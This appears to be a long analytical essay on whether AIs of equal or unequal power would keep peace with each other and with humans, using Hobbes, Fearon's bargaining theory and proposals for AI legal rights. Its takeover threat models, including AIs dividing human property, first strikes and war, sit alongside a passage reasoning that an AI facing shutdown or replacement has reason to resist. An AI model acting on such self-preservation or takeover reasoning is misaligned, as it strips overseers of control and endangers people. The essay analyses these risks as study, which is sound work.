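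| Action | Gain | Who would object and could resist |
|---|---|---|
| One AI takes everything another AI owns | 9.5% for the attacker | The victim and the other eight AIs, with 85.5% between them |
| One AI takes everything people own | 5% for that AI | The other nine AIs |
| All ten divide what people own | 0.5% for each AI | Nobody |

The equal-power argument holds reasonably well among the ten. Each has to fear the combined strength of the others, so a rule against taking another AI's property is in everyone's interest. Backups make little difference, because the other nine could still act together to take the offender's hardware. The rule could fail if one AI found a way to disable the others before they could unite, or if several merged.

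The same rule doesn't protect people. The other nine AIs would object if one AI took everything people own, because it would then have 14.5% and they would have 9.5% each. But they would be objecting to the unequal division, and would have no complaint if all ten AIs split the property equally. Good relations among the AIs might even make things worse for people, since the AIs could divide the property without fighting over it. European governments did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African territory and no African ruler took part.

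The example assumes that no AI cares about people. If one did, it might protect them, much as Hume thought that women could find allies among men. The other nine could overpower it and divide its property and the people's, a total of 14.5% of all resources, or about 1.6% for each attacker. If each attacker would lose more than about 17% of what it already had in the war, they would do better to leave the protector alone. Apart from rough equality, selfish AIs might also keep to human law because they found trade profitable or feared setting a precedent.

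A reader of one online essay wondered whether superintelligences would live in something like a liberal democracy among themselves, but added that this might not matter much to humans if the AIs' values were different enough from ours. The ten AIs, for example, could have courts, contracts and equal votes while people had nothing.

Developers might instead succeed in making every AI care about people without making the AIs trust each other. Ten such AIs might then go to war over which of them was protecting people properly.

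AIs and people could be roughly equal at the start. AIs run on hardware that people own and supply with electricity, so people can switch them off, at least while they know where the AIs are. This is power in Hobbes's sense. It shrinks as AIs take over the power stations and the repairs, and it would be unwise to count on it after that.

### Would inequality bring more peace?

Hobbes thought equality was one of the reasons people fight, so he is hard to cite in support of the idea that equality keeps the peace. If one of two rivals were obviously stronger, the weaker would have little hope of winning and might not try.

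The political scientist A. F. K. Organski made a related claim about states in *World Politics* (1958). In his power transition theory, a dominant state has little reason to fight, and much weaker states don't dare to attack it. War is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order is about as strong as the leader. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counts 16 cases in the last 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics have disputed his choice of cases. Near-equality doesn't make war inevitable, since the United States overtook Britain around 1900 without fighting it.

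If the theory is right, a group of AIs that are roughly equal but improve at different speeds could be very dangerous. The leading models in Epoch AI's index have overtaken each other 17 times in a little over two years. If independent, well-armed AIs did so as often, and each change of leader had a 2% chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war over that period would be about 29%.

So far, AI companies have overtaken one another without attacking each other's data centres. A good explanation is that governments would stop them, while states have no authority above them. Hobbes made the same contrast between citizens, who live under a common power, and kings, who face each other like gladiators with their weapons pointed. On this view, how equal the AIs are matters less than whether some authority can enforce agreements between them.

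Inequality might also prevent fighting without bringing peace in Hobbes's sense. He defined war as the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance of safety. Suppose an AI with 90% of all power regularly demands things from a weaker one, which gives them up because it can't resist. The two may never fight, but by Hobbes's definition they are at war, because the weaker AI has no assurance that the next demand won't be for everything.

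The route to stable inequality may also be violent. Hobbes thought a frightened person would keep subduing others until he saw no power left that could endanger him. An AI that reasoned this way might be peaceful once it had won, but it would already have harmed the parties it defeated.

Hobbes himself wanted a kind of inequality, but one that people set up by agreement to keep the peace. In the terms used for AIs, this is closer to a singleton than to an AI that conquers everybody. *Leviathan* also argues that a ruler has good reason to look after his subjects, because no king can be rich or secure if his people are poor or too weak to fight his enemies. That was a fair point about kings in 1651, but an AI ruler with automated factories and weapons could be rich and secure while its subjects starved, so it would need some other reason to care about them.

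Near-parity among AIs has dangers, and zero-sum contests between them could be terrible for bystanders. But the case for great inequality depends heavily on which AI becomes dominant and what goals it has.

### Equality as something people agree on

The equal-power argument treats equality as a fact. Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, sets out a reading of Hobbes in which people must acknowledge each other as equals for the sake of peace, even though they are not really equal. Without that acknowledgment, they will quarrel endlessly over who is superior and what the superior deserve. In *Elements of Law*, Hobbes called the refusal to acknowledge others as equals "pride".

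This reading fits some human practices better than the equal-power argument does. In most democracies, a billionaire and a beggar have one vote each despite their unequal power. Most societies also protect infants and severely disabled people, who could hardly threaten anyone. This is partly because they have relatives and other sympathisers with some power, but many people also think it would be wrong not to protect them.

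AIs could perhaps adopt the same convention. Equal standing doesn't require equal shares of power, so an AI with 40% of all power could accept the same courts as an AI with 1% and keep what it had. It would give up the chance to take more by force.

Whether a much stronger AI would accept a convention of treating weaker ones as equals depends on why the convention is useful. Two AIs with 55% and 45% of the power between them may disagree about who would win a fight, and could avoid a destructive war by treating each other as equals. If the shares were 99% and 1%, they would have little doubt about who would win. Hobbes was worried about unending conflict, and a war between these two would end quickly. The convention would then have to rest on something besides avoiding war, such as a habit from when the AIs were closer in strength, or a goal of fairness that their developers had given them.

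A convention can also fail when the facts support it, if one side overestimates its lead. Hume wrote that European superiority "tempted us to imagine" that Native Americans were as helpless as the creatures in his example. In fact, Native Americans often resisted and sometimes won. An AI might make the same mistake about its rivals or about humans.

### Liberal democracy under superintelligence

The 2026 essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* applies the equal-power argument to government. It argues that individual rights and limits on government depend on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. In its view, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end that balance even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted, because nobody could resist those controllers.

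In the essay's example, DARPA, an American military research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president orders the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence can defeat the army. DARPA can also refuse a demand from Congress to hand over the system. Democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed it.

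The essay considers two ways out. One is slow progress, provided that many parties control AI at every stage and that each new generation is too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. How demanding is this? Suppose strength is simply the number of copies multiplied by how effective each one is, and a copy of the new model is k times as effective as a copy of the old. Someone who controls the new model can then match everybody else with this share of the hardware:

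share needed = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If the new model is twice as effective, its controller needs a third of all hardware. The share falls to 17% if the model is five times as effective, and to about 5% if it is 20 times as effective. Small improvements would therefore be fairly safe if hardware were spread widely, but a large one would not be. According to the essay, people are unlikely to spread hardware widely, because the best models need supercomputers and developers have strong reasons to keep control. The essay also argues that giving everyone powerful AI would increase the risk of misuse and would probably not be worth it.

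The other option is to build a superintelligence that protects liberal democracy and refuses orders to violate people's rights. Such an AI would have to resist any attempt to change this goal, so a mistake in its design could be permanent. It might also prevent people from replacing today's institutions with better ones.

One reader objected that dozens of serious organisations in rival countries are developing AI, which looks more like a messy contest than a monopoly. The same reader noted that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish stable governments there. Readers also objected that the head of the DARPA project might not be able to count on the staff, since insiders can leak, sabotage or refuse to cooperate, and that a data centre full of brilliant AIs would still depend on its host country for energy and workers.

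All but the first of these objections depend on a takeover needing people's cooperation. Occupying armies fail when the inhabitants won't cooperate, a conspirator fails when the staff refuse, and a data centre stops when nobody supplies it. These are good reasons to expect early takeover attempts to fail. They get weaker if AIs can do the policing, administration and maintenance, so they are better evidence about the next few years than about a world with superintelligence. The first objection, about rival developers, doesn't have this weakness, but it depends on the rivals staying close to each other in capability.

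The reader also compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which led to a dangerous world but not a totalitarian one. In the comments on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* at LessWrong, another reader added that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, didn't take over either. That reader expected DARPA to hand its system to the government, or the government to step in beforehand. Either seems plausible, but bombs are a rather poor comparison because they can't run a city, and Oppenheimer could not have used them without an air force. A handover also wouldn't restore the balance of power. The second reader acknowledged this problem for other countries, since over 95% of the world's people are not American and might have no say in what followed.

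*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the most developed case for optimism. It argues that markets and democracy will remain the best institutions even after AI has transformed the economy, and it compares today's pessimists with Karl Marx. Marx correctly noticed that industry was concentrating wealth and pushing down wages, but he wrongly predicted that this would end in crisis. Wages rose and political power spread, partly because property rights encouraged growth and democracies built welfare states. Nobody could have predicted the details, and Goldstein and Salib think today's pessimists also underestimate how well liberal institutions adapt.

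The comparison with Marx is useful, but it may assume what is in dispute. Industrial workers could strike, and governments needed them as soldiers. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who see democracy as a kind of bargain. In their work, the rich accept this bargain partly because they fear revolution. Goldstein and Salib count this among democracy's strengths, since it lets a society avoid revolt by promising redistribution. If people could no longer strike or revolt successfully, the rich, or the AIs, would have less reason to make or keep that promise. The institutions that proved Marx wrong might then work much less well.

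Goldstein and Salib accept that governments may have to redesign existing institutions radically, for example because AI voters would be easy to reproduce. The way foragers dealt with someone who wanted too much influence also depended on that person being unable to make copies of himself.

Some of their arguments don't rely on equal power. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they argue that markets draw out information that people could not put into words, because buyers reveal what they want by choosing among goods at different prices. Even a very capable central planner would struggle to get this information another way. A dominant AI that cared what people wanted might therefore keep markets running and still see no reason to let people vote.

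## What protects the weaker party when power is very unequal?

Barnett does not think that peace depends on equal power. He points out that economic models of conflict cover parties of very different strength and still usually predict that they will trade, because war wastes resources and may go badly, and the strong want secure property too. He also argues that humans' weakness can also protect them, because AIs that could easily defeat us would have little reason to, just as Jeff Bezos doesn't need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position.

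### The terms of a deal

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational states ever fight, since both could save the cost of a war by settling in advance. Suppose two parties are dividing $100. They could fight over it, which would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

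The same reasoning works for unequal parties. Suppose an AI would beat humanity with probability 0.99, and each side would lose the equivalent of 2% of the prize by fighting. War is then worth 97% of the prize to the AI and minus 1% to people. The AI will accept any deal that gives it at least 97%, and people would rather accept nothing than fight. Both will therefore accept any division that gives people between 0 and 3%.

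So Barnett is right that peace doesn't need equal power, but the terms of the peace depend on power. The most that people can get is

largest share for the weak = chance that the weak would win + cost of war to the strong

which is 1% plus 2% here. They may get much less, because the AI could offer them nothing and they would still do worse by fighting.

Even a tiny share of the economy could make humans rich. If AIs made the economy 10,000 times larger, 0.1% of it would be ten times the size of today's entire economy. Barnett thinks anyone who calls such a future a catastrophe should make clear that they mean one in which humans are rich but hold a small share. One critic replied that perhaps 95% of what they care about is what happens to the resources of space, so losing those peacefully would be about as bad as losing them by force.

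The formula also suggests that the weak can protect themselves by making war more damaging to the strong. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions a "dead hand" system that, if AIs took over, would destroy resources they value. If it raised what the AI would lose by fighting from 2% of the prize to 20%, people's largest possible share would rise from 3% to 21%. But such a system could go off by accident, and a capable AI might disable it before attacking.

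### When the prize is very large

Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the value of the prize, and for an AI the prize could be enormous. One of Barnett's readers imagined an AI that could surround the Sun with machines to collect its energy. Such an AI might not mind a war on Earth that set it back 50 years. If it would lose only a billionth of the prize by fighting, the waste would hardly deter it, and neither would the risk if it were almost certain to win.

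However, an AI that wanted sunlight would also lose almost nothing by letting people keep the whole planet, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If the AI only wants what people have, it should compare what it would lose in a war with the value of the Earth, not the value of the solar system. This supports Barnett's view, though less so in the early years, when an AI would still need the Earth's factories and power stations.

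The comparison changes if people could threaten the larger prize by building another AI with different goals. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 0.1% chance that people would build a rival able to take half of the prize. If it left them free to do so, its expected loss would be 0.05% of the prize, far more than the Earth is worth to it.

An AI might guard against people instead of fighting them, but guarding also takes resources. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a state may prefer war if deterring an opponent forever would take more resources than trying to remove the threat. If guarding against people took 1% of an AI's resources every year, and a war took 10% of one year's resources, guarding would use as much as the war after ten years. Barnett's claim that we would be too weak to threaten AIs therefore depends on whether they could keep us that weak using few resources.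 They might do it by controlling the supply of chips, and people would then lose much of their freedom but not their lives.

### Why deals fail when power is shifting

Fearon's bargaining range contains the deals both sides would prefer to war, but they won't necessarily keep those deals. Suppose people have a 70% chance of winning a war against AIs today, mainly by switching them off, but that chance will fall to 40% next year and stay there. War would harm each side by as much as owning everything for two years is worth. Both sides value each year 5% less than the year before, so owning everything forever is worth 20 times as much as owning it this year.

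| | Worth to people | Worth to AIs |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 12 | 4 |
| People keep everything this year and 30% afterwards | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| People keep 65% forever | 13 | 7 |

Both sides prefer the last row to war. But from next year the AIs could cut people's share to 30%, because people would do no better by fighting then. The AIs can't credibly promise not to use this advantage, so people do better to attack now. Expecting a much worse peace is reason enough, even if people never expect the AIs to attack them.

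In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks if

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the cost of war to the declining side, and δ is the value of next year relative to this year. In the example, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.005. If the AIs' chance of winning rose only from 30% to 32%, the left side would be 0.004, and people would do better to keep the peace. Slower change therefore makes agreements easier to keep, even if it leads to the same place in the end.

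AIs could also be the declining side. One of Barnett's readers suggested that misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with ours, might gain an advantage but expect people to catch up with the help of better-behaved AIs. The misaligned AIs would then have to use their advantage quickly. Barnett answered that this suggestion treats them as a single group, which he doesn't expect them to be.

A large advantage from striking first can also prevent a deal. Suppose AIs would win 90% of the time if they attacked first and 60% if people did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. To keep the peace, the AIs would need at least 80% of the prize and people at least 30%. That totals 110%, so no split could satisfy both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself, but it leaves less room for agreement when there are other problems.

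Small concessions can be dangerous too. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns thought he would use them to demand more. This led to a war that both sides would rather have avoided. People might refuse to hand a few power stations over to AIs for the same reason, however good the price.

Powell finds that a large, rapid shift in power is the mechanism behind all these failures. One remedy is for the rising side to give up some of the sources of its new strength. For example, AIs could leave chip factories under human control, if people could check that the AIs had no others. Deals also sometimes succeed without much trust. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon notes that many long wars end in negotiated settlements, although the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in 1943 largely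 because they thought Hitler would break any agreement.

### What people could still sell

A party that is worse than another at everything can still have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her.

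People could be in Betty's position as long as computing power is scarce. Suppose an AI can use an hour on one computer either to do research worth $1,000 or to steer robots that repair ten machines, while a person can repair one machine an hour. Each repair costs the AI $100 in lost research, so it gains by hiring people for anything less than $100 an hour. But AIs, unlike Alice, can copy themselves. If the AI can rent another computer for $10 an hour, a copy running on it can repair ten machines for $10, so the AI will not pay a person more than $1 an hour.

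If human work becomes worth very little, people might not be able to live on their wages, and AIs would no longer have trade as a reason to leave them alone. Suppose the land and energy that support one person would earn an AI $5 an hour if it used them for computing. If the person does work worth $20 an hour for a wage of $10, the AI gains more from trading than it would from taking the land. If the work is worth only $1 an hour, a selfish AI would rather take the land, unless the law or the likely losses from a fight stop it.

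Something like this happened to horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but their work was no longer worth the land that grew their feed, and they owned none of that land.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if human work lost all its value, but they expect that loss to take longer than many people think. AIs might remain clumsy at some delicate tasks, or they might like to have people do certain things. Barnett expects people to live on capital and pensions, as retired people do now. People's safety would then depend mainly on whether AIs respected their property.

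### Stronger groups with rivals of their own

One optimistic online essay argues that powerful creatures mostly cooperate with weaker ones, avoid them or ignore them. Beekeepers look after bees, swimmers keep away from jellyfish, and hardly anybody thinks about plankton. The essay adds that greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier, as well as violence, so it doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe more likely.

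Fearon's model, however, suggests that the weak will have less to bargain with. When violence takes fewer resources, the strong lose less by going to war, and better machines reduce the value of the weaker side's work. Indifference can also be deadly, as the essay concedes. People have wiped out many rainforest species that they never thought about.

Rivalry among the strong does not reliably protect the weak either. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves, partly so that none would gain much more than the others.

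The Cherokee had several of the protections that optimists hope people will have. They traded with their American neighbours and had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. The army still forced them out in 1838, and thousands died. Settlers wanted the land much more than they wanted to trade with the Cherokee.

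Weaker parties don't always lose to stronger ones. Luxembourg regained its independence after two German occupations and is now one of the richest countries, although it has only about a thousand soldiers. Its strong allies benefit from a general rule against conquest. People could rely on such a rule only if the AIs wanted it to cover people.

### Whose property would the law protect?

Barnett expects AIs to uphold property law out of self-interest. An AI that helps rob people today may be obsolete in a few years, and stronger AIs might then rob it. Barnett points out that societies don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they might be next.

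In the earlier example, ten AIs each had 9.5% of the world's resources and could gain another 0.5% each by dividing what people owned. Suppose this might set a precedent that would later make an AI lose everything it had. An AI that put the chance of this above about 5% (0.5 ÷ 9.5) would do better to leave people's property alone. If people owned only 0.1% of the world's resources, a risk of one in a thousand would be enough to deter it. So Barnett may be right that poverty would give people some protection.

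However, AIs might not regard the treatment of people as a precedent for their own treatment. They could write a law that protected every AI, including the obsolete ones, and nobody else. Ancient Athens, for example, protected its citizens' property for generations while treating slaves as part of that property. Young people support the property rights of the old partly because they expect to be old themselves, but no AI expects to become human.

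The law would be harder to split in this way if people and AIs owned companies together, because taking the people's shares would disrupt the AIs' businesses. It would also be harder if some AIs were close copies of human minds, since it would be unclear who counted as a person. Another of Barnett's readers warned more generally that groups with the power to use force have often taken property from those without it, or taxed them heavily, under laws that the stronger groups could change.

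### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein want people to start shaping the law before AIs can change it themselves. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They focus mainly on AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of defeating people.

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, and those of a replacement would overlap by 80%, the developer has a good reason to switch the AI off. The AI therefore has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game:

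| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Threatening the AIs with punishment makes little difference, because they already expect people to switch them off. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable.

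Trade gives both sides something to lose. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking. Contracts make such trades possible, and rights to own property and claim damages stop people from taking back what they have paid. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

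The proposal still requires each side to trust the other. A side that expects an attack should still attack, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. If a peaceful future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should choose peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out that the parties may value later gains less than earlier ones. They say including this would generally just mean more trades were necessary, but it could undermine the result entirely. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future trades together are worth only 3,000, even if the trading never ends. They do acknowledge that the trading must have no fixed end. If both sides knew when human work would become worthless, each would be tempted to attack just before then, and the other would want to attack earlier still.

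Rights could also make AIs rich quickly and so speed up the shift in power that makes promises hard to keep. The proposal looks most useful while people still have a lot to offer. It could give people time to align AIs better, but it would not protect them indefinitely.

### Are many AIs safer than one?

People would depend less on bargaining if some AIs were on their side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. A single dominant AI would have a 10% chance of being safe for people, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be their allies. This is a large part of why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligences to one. Even with few aligned AIs, people might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

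With ten AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. But if a tenth of the AIs are aligned, they may not hold a tenth of the power. The table shows the aligned AIs' average combined share of power in a population of a million AIs whose power follows a Pareto distribution.

| Rank exponent | If the strongest AI is not aligned (90% chance) | If the strongest AI is aligned (10% chance) |
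|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 4% | 65% |
| 2.75 | 2% | 81% |

When the exponent is low, a large population of AIs gives people reliable allies, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest. When it is 2 or more, our safety depends almost entirely on whether the strongest AI is aligned, and a million AIs are not much safer than one. The effective number of parties, about 2.5 for an exponent of 2, is a better guide to our safety than the number of AIs.

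The calculation assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others' and of its power. If developers all used the same training method, a flaw in it could leave people with no allies. Aligned AIs might be weaker than average because they refused to use ruthless methods, or stronger because people trusted them with more resources.

Aligned AIs with little power can still help people if the other AIs are divided. If two hostile groups each have 45% of the power, aligned AIs with the remaining 10% can decide which one wins, and might ask for people's safety in return. The aligned AIs have much less influence if the hostile groups agree about how to treat people.

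Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also worry that wars between AIs could kill people as bystanders. If the chance of a war that destroys humanity is 1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. After about 230 years, its chance of survival falls below 10%, which is the chance that a single AI would have been safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if conflict among AIs is likely to persist, taking the risk once with a single AI could be safer.

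### The case for concentrated control

A 2026 essay on LessWrong argues that the safest realistic option may be for one person, or a few, to control superintelligence. It assumes the AI obeys its owner, so the outcome depends on the owner's values. In response to the usual objection that power corrupts, the essay argues that the struggle for power corrupts instead, and that no ruler has yet been truly secure.

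Past rulers feared rivals, needed their subjects' labour and often got bad advice. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo to obtain rubber. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need anyone's labour, could get honest advice, and could make everybody rich at almost no cost. The essay puts the chance of a good outcome at 90–99% and expects most rulers to become kinder over centuries of safety and reflection.

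These numbers have little evidence behind them, and the author says they are very uncertain. If nobody has ever had secure power, we can't learn much from history about what it does to people. The struggle to become the ruler might favour ruthless people, and a ruler who disliked criticism could order the AI to flatter them. A ruler who needed nobody's labour would also have one less selfish reason to keep people alive. Even a 1% chance of a terrible ruler is a large risk if nobody could ever remove them.

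The essay makes a better argument against the alternative, spreading AI widely. If millions of people each had an AI that could invent new weapons, one vicious owner might cause a disaster. Preventing this might require someone to watch every workshop and computer, and the watcher would have the concentrated power that spreading AI widely was supposed to avoid. The author hopes that many parties might run such a system together but has not seen a convincing plan, and thinks a slowdown in AI development would be better still.

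### How many people should share power?

*The value of moral diversity*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to a million, if they differ from each other about as much as randomly chosen people do now.

In one of its models, a few powerholders are "bodhisattvas", who want to use as much of space as possible to do good. A few others are rivals, who want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Everyone else cares mainly about nearby galaxies, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest of space. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of that space. The last column of the table adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce that value to zero. It assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and one in a million is a destroyer.

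| Powerholders | Average value without destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Adding powerholders helps at first because it raises the chance that at least one is a bodhisattva. Beyond about 100,000, adding more mostly raises the risk that one is a destroyer. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, because the others would probably see the danger and demand safeguards. The LessWrong essay treats this risk as much more serious, which largely explains why it favors fewer powerholders.

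Forethought gives other reasons to want power shared among more than a handful of people. A dictator surrounded by flatterers might never hear a good objection. Most of the benefit of having equals who disagree comes with the first ten to a hundred. Larger groups can also pay for things that everybody values a little. If each person values a dollar spent on a shared project as much as a tenth of a cent spent on their own projects, everyone in a group of more than 1,000 gains when they all contribute, provided they can enforce an agreement to do so.

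The results depend heavily on guesses, such as how common bodhisattvas are, which Forethought puts anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought suspects that the best number of people to hold power is higher than in its models, partly because people who seize power in small groups tend to be alike and may have worse values than average.

In the model of bodhisattvas and rivals, both groups also have the same resources per person on average. If one powerholder had 90% of everything, a million others sharing the remaining 10% would add much less than the table shows. The same problem could arise with AIs that held power in their own right, because a million copies with identical values would add no more moral diversity than one.
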